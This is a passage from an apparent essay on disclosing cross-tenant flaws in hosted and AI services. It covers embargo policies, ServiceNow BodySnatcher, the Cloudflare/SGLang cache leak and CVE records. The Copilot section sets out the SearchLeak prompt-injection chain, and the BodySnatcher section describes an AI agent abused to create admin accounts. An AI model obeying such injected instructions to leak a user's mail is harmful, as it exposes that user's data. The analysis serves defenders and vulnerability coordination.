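Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller can consider whether it trusts the recipient to follow instructions to return or destroy the data. That trust doesn't undo the breach, but it can make a risk to people unlikely enough that the controller doesn't need to report the breach to the regulator. The EDPB had in mind recipients such as a regular supplier. A researcher with a public record and a signed agreement comes close to being such a recipient, but an anonymous researcher is harder to trust. Under HIPAA, a satisfactory assurance that the recipient has destroyed the information can likewise help show that the risk is low.

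Outsiders can't verify that a researcher deleted the data, so precise details matter more than strong promises. A researcher who discloses a remaining backup is more believable than one who certifies that "all data has been permanently destroyed". Vendors shouldn't ask for that certification, because few people know what every cloud backup contains.

The statement is also a signed admission of access, which could be used against the researcher under anti-hacking law. A researcher without a safe harbour should get legal advice before signing. The vendor can reduce the risk by confirming in writing that the researcher followed its policy, and by removing the researcher's name before passing the statement to the customer.

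A deletion statement covers only the copies the researcher made. If the flaw was live for 120 days, the customer still needs the vendor to say who else could have opened the invoice and which of those days the vendor's logs cover.

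## Agreeing when to publish

A vendor can tell exposed customers about a flaw long before it tells the public. The document service's vendor could email every customer with a stored document this week and still ask the researcher to keep the method confidential until next month. This agreed period of confidentiality is called an embargo. Most customs about its length come from installed software, so when one repair protects every customer at once, a researcher can fairly ask why the embargo should continue after the repair.

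### The deadlines in use

CERT/CC normally discloses a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It chose this period to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time to respond. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix depends on something slow, such as changing a technical standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software from any company, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, which gives users time to install the update. If it doesn't, the team publishes on day 90, though a vendor that is nearly ready can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

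In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. The team was worried about shared components, because after one project fixes its code, the products that contain that code take weeks or months to pick up the fix. With an early notice, the companies behind those products at least know that a fix is coming.

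OpenAI and Anthropic also report flaws in other people's software, often flaws their models found. OpenAI's June 2025 policy sets no deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more complicated flaws that would take longer to fix. That suits a maintainer who is working hard on a difficult repair, but it leaves users unprotected if the maintainer neglects the flaw. Anthropic's 2026 policy, which is closer to Project Zero's, gives maintainers 90 days by default. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a fix before publishing technical details.

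### What a hosted fix changes

The extra 30 or 45 days make sense only if someone still has to install a fix, which isn't the case for a flaw in one vendor's own hosted system. Cloudflare published its account of the Containers flaw five days after clearing the last of the leftover data, and publishing that soon harmed no customers.

A vendor may still have good reasons to ask for time. Once the attack method is public, curious people try it on the repaired service, and their requests clutter the logs that investigators are searching. Stolen keys are a bigger problem, because a public announcement gives a thief a reason to use them before customers replace them. The vendor should therefore replace exposed keys, or have customers replace them, before it publishes.

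But an investigation can go on indefinitely. A vendor that wants more time, as OpenAI did after Uzonyi's report, should say what it is still checking and when it expects to finish.

Another reason to delay publication is that, after a narrow repair like Microsoft's for API Connections, publishing the method gives attackers a head start on finding variants of the flaw. The vendor should look for similar mistakes first, but this no longer needs to take months. In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) wrote that it had pointed Anthropic's Mythos and other security-focused models at live code in critical parts of its infrastructure. A vendor with tools like these can probably search for variants of a known flaw in days or a couple of weeks.

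The strongest reasons to delay publication involve people the hosted fix doesn't reach. Some customers may run their own copy of the product, as happened with ServiceNow, and other companies may use the component that contained the bug, as happened with Cloudflare.

### ServiceNow's BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells a platform that large companies use for IT support and other internal work. It hosts a separate copy of the software, called an instance, for most customers, while the others run the software themselves. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that anyone who knew a user's email address could act as that user on an affected instance, even without an account. AppOmni called the flaw BodySnatcher.

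BodySnatcher was a defect repeated across ServiceNow customers' instances, not a failure of the isolation between them. Customers can connect ServiceNow's chatbot to outside tools such as Slack. The outside tool first presents a secret, which works like a password for the connection. ServiceNow then links the person typing to a ServiceNow account, so that the chatbot acts with that person's permissions. Both steps failed in the connections that ServiceNow added for AI agents. AppOmni explains that these connections came with the same secret in every customer's instance, so anyone who learned it could use it on all of them. They also accepted an email address as sufficient proof of who was typing, without a second login step.

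AppOmni thought the two mistakes did little harm by themselves. The chatbot's replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so the most an attacker could do was send IT staff a request that seemed to come from an administrator. An AI agent made the flaw critical. ServiceNow's AI application came with an example agent that could create records in any database table. An attacker posing as an administrator could tell the agent to create an account with full rights, and the attacker could then log in to that account. ServiceNow removed the agent after the report.

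AppOmni's timeline and the CVE record that MITRE (2026) hosts give these dates:

- **October 23, 2025:** AppOmni reports the flaw, and ServiceNow acknowledges the report.
- **October 28:** ServiceNow reserves a CVE identifier.
- **October 30:** ServiceNow repairs most hosted instances, emails customers and publishes a support article that credits Costello.
- **January 12, 2026:** ServiceNow publishes the CVE record, 81 days after the report. Press coverage follows within days.

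ServiceNow repaired the flaw seven days after the report, which is fast. The 74-day delay before publication is harder to judge, and AppOmni's timeline doesn't explain it. The delay didn't help hosted customers whose instances ServiceNow had already repaired. It gave self-hosted customers time to install the update, which helped because ServiceNow had told them about it at the start. If ServiceNow hadn't told them until January, the delay would only have prolonged their exposure.

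Some hosted customers may also have needed the time. AppOmni wrote that hosted customers didn't have to do anything, but in its record ServiceNow mentions separate updates for "hosted customers with unique configurations" and recommends that customers apply an update if they haven't yet. A vendor that says it has fixed its hosted service should check for such exceptions before it counts all hosted customers as safe.

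The delay in publishing the details had a drawback even for customers whose instances were already fixed. AppOmni warns that the fix doesn't remove the risk from insecure settings in other connections and agents. A company that built its own chatbot connection may have made the same mistake with email addresses, and is much more likely to check for it after reading how BodySnatcher worked. Still, the 74-day delay doesn't seem to have led to any known harm. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported in January that nobody had seen the flaw exploited, though systems without the update were still at risk.

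### Cloudflare and SGLang

Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the Workers AI leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source model server. Cloudflare could correct its own configuration in an afternoon, but it couldn't update other companies' machines, which had the same bug.

Cloudflare had set up the model to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache memory pool on the machines that process prompts had room for only 681,280, about 65% of that. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch. According to Cornelißen, it assumed SGLang would reject any prompt that didn't fit, and its tests checked speed and status codes but not the content of the answers.

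SGLang marked these prompts as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder. But a later check tested only whether a request had finished, so the rejected request continued. Cloudflare used one group of machines to read prompts and another to write answers. The first group filled a single page of memory for the placeholder. The second group then read all the pages reserved for the original prompt, including those that still held other customers' text, and the server returned a success status code.

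All 155 affected responses were to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. That exact threshold probably made the count possible, since a vendor can log a prompt's length without keeping its text.

Most of these dates come from Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's account, and the rest from Cornelißen:

- **July 6, 2026:** An SGLang user reports the bug on the project's public issue tracker, but as garbage output and not as a leak.
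- **August 27:** Cloudflare launches the model with the undersized pool.
- **September 8:** Gadi Evron of the security firm Knostic reports the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty, late in the day.
- **September 9:** Cloudflare reproduces the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. It withdraws the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restores it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched copy of SGLang.
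- **October 19:** SGLang releases version 0.5.22, the oldest version that Cloudflare recommends.
- **October 26:** Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts on the same day.

Anyone could read the July entry's description of the bug for 64 days before Evron's report, but apparently nobody realised that the garbage might be other people's text. Maintainers of software that reuses memory between customers should treat nonsense in an answer as a possible leak until they know where it came from.

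#### The status notice

While the model was unavailable on September 9, Cloudflare told customers that it was investigating "increased Workers AI errors when attempting to use GLM 5.3". The copy of the notice in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) contains nothing about exposed data. The notice was true, since customers who tried the model that afternoon would have got errors, but it gave them no reason to check the answers they had received since August 27 or to keep their logs. The full explanation came almost seven weeks later.

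Cloudflare had a reason to be careful, because a notice about leftover memory and very long prompts could have led attackers to other companies that ran SGLang. It could have avoided that risk by withholding the method and still warned customers about the exposure, with a notice such as "We have taken GLM-5.3 offline to investigate a security problem. Please keep your records of its answers since August 27." Digital Matters and Cornelißen both note that Cloudflare's post doesn't say whether it contacted the affected customers.

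#### Who tells the project

A researcher who gets a stranger's text from a hosted model usually can't tell which program is at fault. Evron's report went to Cloudflare, which had the logs and the source code. The company that finds the cause should be the one to report it to the upstream developers of the shared component, within days, with a test that triggers the bug and, if possible, a patch. It should also tell the researcher that it has done this. Otherwise the developers may get two versions of the same report and two different requests for secrecy.

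#### Who else runs the component

SGLang is free to download, so its developers have no customer list. Cornelißen explains that the bug affected operators who use separate machines to process prompts and generate answers, and who move the cache between them with the transfer systems Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server that doesn't use such a transfer wasn't affected by the bug.

The SGLang team also described a wider group of related bugs. If a customer cancels a request while the first machine is still sending data, the late data can end up in memory now assigned to somebody else's request. Default configurations had this problem from early 2025, so an operator with a large enough memory pool could still be vulnerable.

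A project can privately warn a few large operators about a flaw before it releases a fix, but each extra recipient might leak the information. Most small operators can only learn of the flaw from a public announcement.

By October 26, version 0.5.21 protected Mooncake and NIXL by default and 0.5.22 also protected MORI, but some corrections were still waiting for 0.5.23. Publishing before every fix was ready was defensible because SGLang's code is public. Attackers can compare two versions to see what changed, so waiting longer would mostly have kept operators uninformed. Operators on older release lines would get no fix however long the parties waited. The team released SGLang 1.0 on December 4. According to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), it has clearer rules for compatibility and upgrades, which may make these operators less reluctant to upgrade.

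#### Who sets the date

No rule gives any of the parties authority over the others. Cloudflare's customers were safe from this bug after September 9, but other SGLang operators stayed exposed until they updated. The upstream project should propose the publication date, because its users have the most to lose if the details come out too early. The company that hosts the service and the researcher can then accept it or object.

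This works only if the maintainers respond. In July 2026, CERT/CC published six other flaws in SGLang after its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. Several of them let an attacker run code on the server. The maintainers had begun to replace the unsafe data format behind some of the flaws, but operators had no patch to install. CERT/CC told them to keep the service away from untrusted networks and to switch off the parts they didn't use.

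Less than three months later, the same project published jointly with Cloudflare. Cloudflare may have got more attention because it was a large user with a confirmed leak and could patch the software itself. An individual researcher or a small company has less to offer, but a tested patch would probably help them get attention too.

Waiting to publish is much harder to justify when attackers already know the flaw. In November 2026, someone used another flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, which sells private access to AI models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. NEAR AI fixed its own servers, reported the flaw to SGLang and published its report on November 9, the day after the intruder could have been watching.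 It named SGLang and the type of flaw but left out the method. This gave other operators enough information to restrict access to their servers without telling the attacker anything new.

### Tenable's dispute with Microsoft

In 2023, the security company Tenable and Microsoft disagreed about how long a cross-tenant repair may take and what to tell customers in the meantime. Customers of Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, can write small programs that connect their applications to other services. Microsoft ran these programs on hosts that didn't properly check who was calling them. An outsider who worked out a host's address could use the host and sometimes get the secrets in the customer's code. Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, said its researchers had quickly found a bank's authentication secrets.

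Tenable reported the flaw on March 30. Microsoft released a first fix on June 7 and told Tenable in early July that the flaw was gone. On July 10, Tenable replied that some existing programs were still exposed. Microsoft then planned to finish the repair by September 28. Tenable agreed to hold back the technical details until that date, but on July 31 it published a short notice that the flaw existed. Two days later, Yoran publicly called Microsoft's conduct "grossly irresponsible, if not blatantly negligent". Microsoft completed the repair the same day.

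Yoran complained that more than 120 days had passed and that the bank and other customers were still vulnerable without knowing it, so they couldn't take precautions.

Microsoft answered that its June fix had protected most customers. The July report concerned a very small number of deleted programs that Microsoft kept for a while in case customers wanted them back. Microsoft argued that a hasty repair can break customers' applications, and that vendors must balance speed against quality. It had also searched for suspicious access and found only the researcher's.

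Microsoft had a good argument for testing, because a repair to a platform that runs other companies' code can stop their businesses. But the need for testing doesn't explain why customers had to wait for a warning. If they had known, they could have replaced their secrets in April. The September date also looks later than necessary, since Microsoft finished eight weeks early, two days after Tenable's notice. The work may have been nearly complete by then, but the publicity probably helped speed it up.

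Tenable's short notice now looks like an early version of what Project Zero began doing two years later. The dispute also shows why the parties should agree on what "fixed" means. Under Project Zero's rules, a vendor doesn't get a new 90 days if its first repair is incomplete. Those rules would have ended the embargo on June 28, before Tenable discovered that programs were still exposed.

### How AI changes the length of an embargo

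An embargo works only while nobody else finds the flaw. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers on the oss-security mailing list whether it was still realistic to expect that. Stanley was tempted to stop keeping reports secret when a researcher had used a language model to find the flaw, and to assume that others could easily find it too.

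In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) gives practical reasons for making reports public at once. The projects, which keep flaws secret for at most 90 days, had so many reports that private handling was causing accidents, and details were getting out before fixes were ready. Developers under pressure were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with the fixes. With public reports, the whole community could help, not only a few exhausted coordinators.

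Dahlman (2026), replying in the same thread, thinks it matters how hard the flaw was to find. Many people could repeat a search that used a small free model on a desktop computer, but few would repeat one that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dahlman also argues that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, so dropping embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often. Anthropic's figures from that month also suggest that fixing lags behind finding. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, though many had been found recently.

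Invalid reports can delay a vendor's response to valid ones. The curl project, whose data transfer tool is built into many products, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written submissions. A vendor in the same position may take weeks to reach a genuine cross-tenant report, and those weeks count against any deadline that starts when the report is submitted. The reporter can help by putting the two-account proof in the first lines.

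#### How much rediscovery matters

Suppose there used to be a 10% chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within 90 days, and AI makes such finds five times as frequent. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance rises to

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$$

Getting it back to 10% would require an embargo of 18 days instead of 90. These figures are invented, but rediscovery does happen. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes how its team reported an SGLang flaw to the maintainers on March 10, 2026, and Orca Security published the same flaw the next day. One coincidence can't show how common this is, but an embargo that Antiproof agreed to on March 10 would have been useless by March 11.

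This calculation is a reason to fix flaws within 18 days, but not to publish on day 18 if a flaw is still open, because publishing it then raises the chance that someone else knows about it from 41% to near certainty.

Rediscovery is also a greater risk for open components than for closed services. Anyone can give SGLang's source code to a model and ask for bugs. To find the missing tenant check in a hosted document service, a person or an AI agent has to send requests to the live system, and those requests leave traces. The vendor should search its logs for the flaw's signature throughout the embargo. If a stranger's requests begin to match, someone else has found the flaw and the vendor should end the embargo.

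#### Pasting embargoed reports into AI services

Stanley first worried that AI companies would train their models on embargoed reports and that the models would reveal them to other users. The replies were fairly reassuring. Some of Stanley's colleagues pointed out that new data took around six months to reach a public model, longer than their projects' longest embargo. Dahlman added that the list itself allows embargoes of at most 14 days. Some business contracts also guarantee that one customer's text won't influence what another customer sees.

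A more immediate danger is that someone steals the prompt. Dragos caught thieves stealing prompts, and the intruder at NEAR AI could have done the same. A contract that forbids training doesn't prevent this theft. With a cross-tenant flaw, the affected AI service may itself expose the prompt. For example, a developer who pastes the details of a cache leak into the service may be sending them to strangers through that same leak. For cross-tenant flaws, developers should use a model on their own machines or leave AI out of the repair until the flaw is closed.

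Stanley settled on the moderate position of avoiding embargoes unless necessary and being careful with shared AI services during them. That seems right for cross-tenant flaws as well, though the parties still have to decide how long an embargo is necessary and set a publication date.

### A rule for choosing the date

The researcher and the vendor can work out a date from the facts that matter in these cases:

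- $R$ is the day the vendor received the report.
- $F$ is the day the vendor closed the last route to the data, including any variants it found.
- $N$ is the day by which the vendor had notified exposed customers and replaced any exposed keys.
- $U$ is the day a fixed version became available to everyone who has to install one.
- $a$ is the time those people get to install it, which could be seven days if the source code is public and 30 days if it isn't.

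The publication date is then

$$P = \min\bigl(R + 90,\ \max(F,\ N,\ U + a)\bigr)$$

If nobody has to install anything, $U + a$ drops out. Suppose the vendor of the document service receives a report on December 1, adds the missing check on December 2, finds no variants, and finishes notifying customers on December 9. It can publish that same day.

The dates below are those that the rule and other organisations' periods would have produced for the two recent cases. For SGLang, the fix date is October 19, when version 0.5.22 came out. The rule's dates assume that the vendors had notified exposed customers by then.

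| Basis for the date | ServiceNow | Cloudflare and SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 45 days after the report | December 7, 2025 | October 23, 2026 |
| Project Zero, 30 days after the fix | November 29, 2025 | November 18, 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 45 days after the fix | December 14, 2025 | December 3, 2026 |
| The rule above | November 29, 2025 | October 26, 2026 |
| Actual publication | January 12, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |

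Operators of open-source software get less time to install a fix, even though they need as long as anyone else, because attackers can tell from the fix where the bug was. A project whose users can't update within a week could reasonably ask for two weeks, but it should also tell them how to protect themselves until then, as CERT/CC did in July.

If attackers are using the flaw, the vendor should warn customers immediately and tell them what to do, even if the attack method stays secret. If the flaw is still open after 90 days, the researcher should publish a warning without the working attack. A vendor that needs longer can ask for one extension, perhaps the 14 days Project Zero allows, if it names the unfinished task and the date it will be finished.

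The rule can't override a contract or a law, such as Microsoft's bounty terms or Belgium's requirement of consent to publish. The best time to discuss the publication date is in the first week, when neither side has much reason to be angry with the other.

When several parties are involved, they should also agree in advance on what ends the embargo early. If an operator leaks the details or a second researcher publishes them, everyone should publish their advice that day, because further delay would only keep it from the people who need it to protect themselves.

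## What the public record should say

A blog post published the day an embargo ends reaches only the people who happen to read it. A customer who signs up a year later, or finds something odd in an old log, needs a record they can search for. This is usually an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue that gives each recorded vulnerability an identifier. Scanners, which check a company's machines for known flaws, rely on these entries. For years, the catalogue mostly left out flaws in services that only the vendor runs.

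### Who assigns a CVE

The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign identifiers and publish records. These CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) include many vendors, which cover their own products, as well as research companies, national response teams and bug bounty platforms. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give a vendor that is a CNA the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw in its product. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, another CNA has to assign the identifier.

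When the vendor isn't a CNA, a researcher can turn to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE. MITRE describes 2026 as a very difficult year for everyone who produces vulnerability data, largely because of AI, so the researcher may have to wait.

A CNA may not turn a flaw down solely because it is in a cloud or AI product. It should disclose the flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess a risk. Most cross-tenant flaws meet at least one of these tests. If all known affected products exist only as hosted services, the CNA adds the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to the record.

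The rules are weak here because they use the word "should", which they define as a recommendation. They also forbid a CNA from assigning an identifier to a flaw that nobody expects to make public. A vendor that fixes a cross-tenant flaw without disclosing it therefore breaks no binding rule, and no record will exist unless the researcher publishes.

Not everyone is familiar with the current rules. A poster on the Full Disclosure mailing list complained that two CVEs for a hosted whistleblowing service had been withdrawn, although the vendor had acknowledged both flaws. Art Manion replied that it would have been better to keep the records and mark them as covering a hosted service. Manion added that for a time only the provider could assign or request a CVE for such a service, but that this restriction is gone.

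Products that share vulnerable code also share one CVE identifier. A CVE for the SGLang bug that leaked the 155 responses Digital Matters described would list the affected versions of SGLang, but a Cloudflare customer would still need Cloudflare's own post to learn when Workers AI was exposed.

### How Microsoft and Google changed course

An early CVE rule excluded flaws in software that customers didn't control, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked for comments on changing it. In 2019 the CVE programme began allowing CVEs for cloud flaws, but only if customers or other companies had to act to resolve them. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) says the company followed this rule, issuing cloud CVEs when it wanted to tell people to act.

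Researchers saw this as a way to avoid embarrassment. In June 2022, a year before the Power Platform dispute, Tenable's Amit Yoran accused Microsoft of "silently" patching one of two flaws in Azure Synapse, a data analysis service, and playing down the risk (Data Center Knowledge, *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers*).

The CVE Program revised its rules in May 2024. The next month, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. Google Cloud made the same promise later that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

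Both companies have since published records that would not have existed before. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a 2026 CVE for a missing permission check in three data products, BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise. The flaw could have let an attacker take over another tenant's code repository as it was being created. The aggregator vuln.today lists another CVE for Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a hosted search product, where an attacker could work out the names of other tenants' storage areas. That record gives "versions prior to 2026-04-27" as affected, which is more useful to customers of a hosted product than a version number.

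The promises cover only flaws the vendor rates as critical. In September 2025 Google fixed flaws in Looker Studio, its reporting tool, that allowed unauthorised access to data through shared reports and an AI chat feature. Google rated them High, and their entry in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* has no CVE.

It's hard to name the SaaS and AI vendors that issue no such records, because a missing record can also mean that nobody has found a serious flaw. OpenAI and Writer are likely examples. The Bugcrowd page for the ChatGPT flaw that Uzonyi reported shows no CVE. Writer apparently didn't get one for WriteOut either, judging by The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (2026). ServiceNow did publish a CVE for BodySnatcher, but some of its customers had to install an update.

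### Is a record useful if there is nothing to patch?

Critics of these CVEs argue that security teams already have more entries than they can handle, and that an entry for a flaw the vendor has fixed wastes an analyst's time. If company policy or an auditor requires a response to every critical CVE, someone has to document that no action was needed. Microsoft conceded that not all customers would want to spend time on such records, and added a column to its update guide so customers can filter them out.

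Security Point Break (2026) argues that eight Microsoft cloud CVEs that appeared in May 2026, none with known exploitation, matter precisely because customers have nothing to patch. The provider repairs the platform, but the customer still has to deal with whatever the flaw exposed before the fix. A customer that knows the dates of the exposure can search its logs for that period, replace keys and decide whether it has to tell anyone.

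That is the better argument, because the filter removes most of the downside. But the argument holds only if the record contains dates and a description of what was exposed, and many records contain neither.

Records could also help buyers compare vendors, but comparing the number of records would be misleading. A vendor with 20 cloud CVEs may be less secure than one with none, or just more open about its flaws. Incentives also affect counts. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) found that companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, published significantly more CVEs after joining than a control group did. The paper noted that members have a reason to report many fixes, since doing so advertises their place in a select group. A buyer would learn more by reading two vendors' records and checking which one gives dates, causes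 and the period its logs cover.

### Lists outside the CVE system

While CVE mostly excluded hosted services, researchers built their own catalogues. The best known is the Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database, which two Wiz researchers, Alon Schindel and Amitai Cohen, started with the cloud security engineer Scott Piper. According to The Stack, it absorbed a list of cloud providers' security mistakes that Piper had kept for years. The database aims to list all publicly known cloud vulnerabilities, according to Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*. Anyone can propose an entry or a correction through GitHub.

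In *Security industry call to action*, Wiz called for a database of cloud flaws because customers notified by email have no good way to record which resources they have already checked, and flaws announced this way often stay unfixed. TechTarget added that vendors had no incentive to disclose cloud flaws that got no CVE and needed no patch. The Cloud Security Alliance also started a list of flaws, partly because CVE's coverage of services was unclear (*Why We Created the Global Security Database*).

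A community list can include a flaw without the vendor's agreement, and its editors can describe a whole incident, whereas a CVE covers one defect. But the volunteer editors depend on what others publish, so they can't supply the dates of exposure if the vendor never gave them. Wiz, which sponsors the database, also sells cloud security products and finds many of the flaws itself, although the public editing history makes any bias easier to spot.

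Finders can also assign their own identifiers. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* covers a flaw in Supabase, a database platform with an AI assistant. The server relied on the user's browser to specify which organisation's AI privacy settings applied, so one organisation's database contents could go to OpenAI under another's more permissive settings. The entry gives the steps, a suggested fix and a contact address, which is more than most CVE records offer. But customers need to know that Anthropic's list exists, because ordinary scanners don't check it.

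### Three AI products, three records

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's email, meetings and files. In June 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-42824, a record of a Copilot flaw it had already fixed. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence, attributing it to "command injection" that let an attacker "disclose information over a network". Microsoft marked the flaw as critical and not exploited, and told customers they did not need to act. It gave no exposure dates or log period.

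A customer can't tell from the description which flaw this was. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) shows that a different Copilot flaw, published two weeks earlier, had an identical title and description.

The useful details came from the finders at the security firm Varonis. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes a chain with three steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim a link to Copilot's search page with instructions in the search box's address parameter. When the victim clicks, Copilot follows them and searches the victim's mailbox.
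2. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen text. Microsoft's filter turns such code into harmless text, but only once the answer is complete, and the browser requests the image while Copilot is still writing.
3. The browser may load images only from approved sites, which include Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The image address therefore points to Bing's image search, which fetches the attacker's address and delivers the text.

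Copilot used the victim's own permissions, so the chain exposed one user's data and didn't break tenant isolation. That data could still include email, login codes, calendars and shared files. Taler recommends watching for Copilot search links that contain HTML tags or instructions to put data in image URLs. A customer could look for the same pattern in old email and in web logs that keep full URLs, but Microsoft's sentence doesn't give enough detail for anyone to work out that search.

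A short description can be more specific than this. *CVE-2026-12686* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cyber-security institute, explains in three sentences that a logged-in user could access other companies' billing data by changing a company number in a request.

#### Dify

Dify is an open-source platform for building AI applications. Companies can run it themselves or use Dify's cloud service, where anyone can sign up for free. Shani and Zaban (2026), in *DifyTap*, describe four flaws that they found for the security firm Zafran. Three of them had cross-tenant effects in the cloud:

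- Anyone with an account that could build applications could switch on tracing, a monitoring feature, for another tenant's application and have every later message and answer sent to themselves. They needed the application's internal number, which Dify gave to anyone who could open the application.
- A request for a plugin's icon could use `../` steps to reach an internal service that handles every tenant's plugins.
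- The document preview returned the first 3,000 characters of any tenant's document to anyone who had its long random identifier.

The fourth flaw let an application's users read files belonging to other users in the same tenant by attaching a file's identifier to a message and asking the chatbot to repeat the contents.

VulnCheck, not Dify, assigned the CVEs. VulnCheck is a security company and a CNA, and it published the last of them on May 18, 2026. Its *Dify < 1.14.2 Authorization Bypass via Trace Configuration Endpoints* (2026) clearly describes the tracing flaw and links to the repaired code. A company that runs Dify can compare version numbers, look for tracing destinations it doesn't recognise, and search its web server logs.

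For the plugin flaw, however, the public record differs from the finders' account. VulnCheck's *Dify v1.14.1 Path Traversal via Plugin Daemon Internal API Access* (2026) lists versions up to 1.14.1 as affected and describes the attackers as logged-in users. Shani and Zaban write that the icon request needed no login. They also write that 1.14.2 is only partially patched and that the complete fix is in 1.15.0, and they recommend firewall rules for anyone still running 1.14.2. A customer who relied on the record alone could upgrade to 1.14.2 and think the problem was solved. On the other hand, VulnCheck rates the possible loss of data as high, while the finders write that an attacker could currently reach little more than performance data.

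Shani and Zaban first reported a flaw on December 14, 2025. According to VulnCheck, the flaws became public on March 30, which left companies that run Dify themselves without even the partial fix for 50 days. Scanners may not have helped, because Dify's container images don't list Dify as a component, and many scanners look only for listed components. This explanation is plausible, although Zafran sells a scanner feature that addresses the problem.

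Cloud customers learn much less. Version numbers don't help them, and neither VulnCheck nor the finders say when Dify fixed its cloud service, whether it searched its logs, or whether it notified anyone.

#### ChatGPT

The only public records of the ChatGPT flaw are the Bugcrowd page and Uzonyi's account. The page's title still lists prompt injection as the cause, an explanation Uzonyi has withdrawn, so anyone searching for isolation failures could easily miss it.

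Now that the report is public, Uzonyi could request a CVE. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) handling the request would have to judge whether a vulnerability existed from a contradictory account and OpenAI's admission of a technical issue. If it can't reach a clear decision after a real effort, under the rules it should lean towards assigning an identifier. A record based on this evidence would give the flaw an identifier but add almost nothing to what customers already know.

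| A customer's question | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Dify | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a CVE? | Yes, from Microsoft | Yes, four, from VulnCheck | None shown |
| What could an attacker reach? | "Information", according to Microsoft; email, calendars and files, according to Taler | Chats, parts of documents and an internal service | Possibly another user's file, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed |
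| When was my data exposed? | No dates | Version numbers, but no dates for the cloud service | No dates |
| Did anyone exploit it? | "No", without a log period | No statement from Dify | No statement from OpenAI |
| What can I check? | Old email and web logs, using Taler's description | If self-hosted, the version, tracing settings and server logs; in the cloud, at most the tracing settings | Nothing specific |

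### Should the record name the vendor?

The research company SemiAnalysis rates "neoclouds", cloud providers that rent out processors for AI. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 of them and found that several exposed other customers' data. They named none of the providers where they had reached this data, but did name Microsoft's Azure for running an outdated NVIDIA driver.

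One provider gave the researchers a monitoring dashboard that also showed another customer's machine. They reported this, kept looking, and found that the dashboard's access key worked for every tenant's logs and measurements, including those of banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, they ran code in a second tenant that the provider had set up for them. Another tenant there sold AI models to the public through OpenRouter, so an attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts and alter the answers.

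#### What anonymity protects

While a flaw is open, withholding the provider's name protects its customers, because attackers don't know where to look. That reason no longer applied when SemiAnalysis published. By then, every provider had confirmed its repairs in writing or the testers had checked them, all within the 90 days the testers had set.

That left mostly the providers' reputations and SemiAnalysis's relationship with them. The relationship has some public value, because SemiAnalysis can't run its tests unless providers keep supplying clusters. Naming providers also exposes the publisher to pressure. After an April 2026 article about an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible machines because it could hurt the brand. SemiAnalysis refused and corrected only a wrong date.

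#### What customers lose

A bank that rents software from one of the 25 providers can't tell whether its data was exposed. It can ask the provider, but the provider has a strong incentive to answer vaguely. Careful providers suffer too, because they come under the same suspicion as careless ones.

The CVE catalogue won't supply the missing public record. The testers used configuration mistakes and flaws that were already public, and they don't expect the work to produce any CVEs. A CVE record for an outdated component describes the component but doesn't identify the provider that failed to update it.

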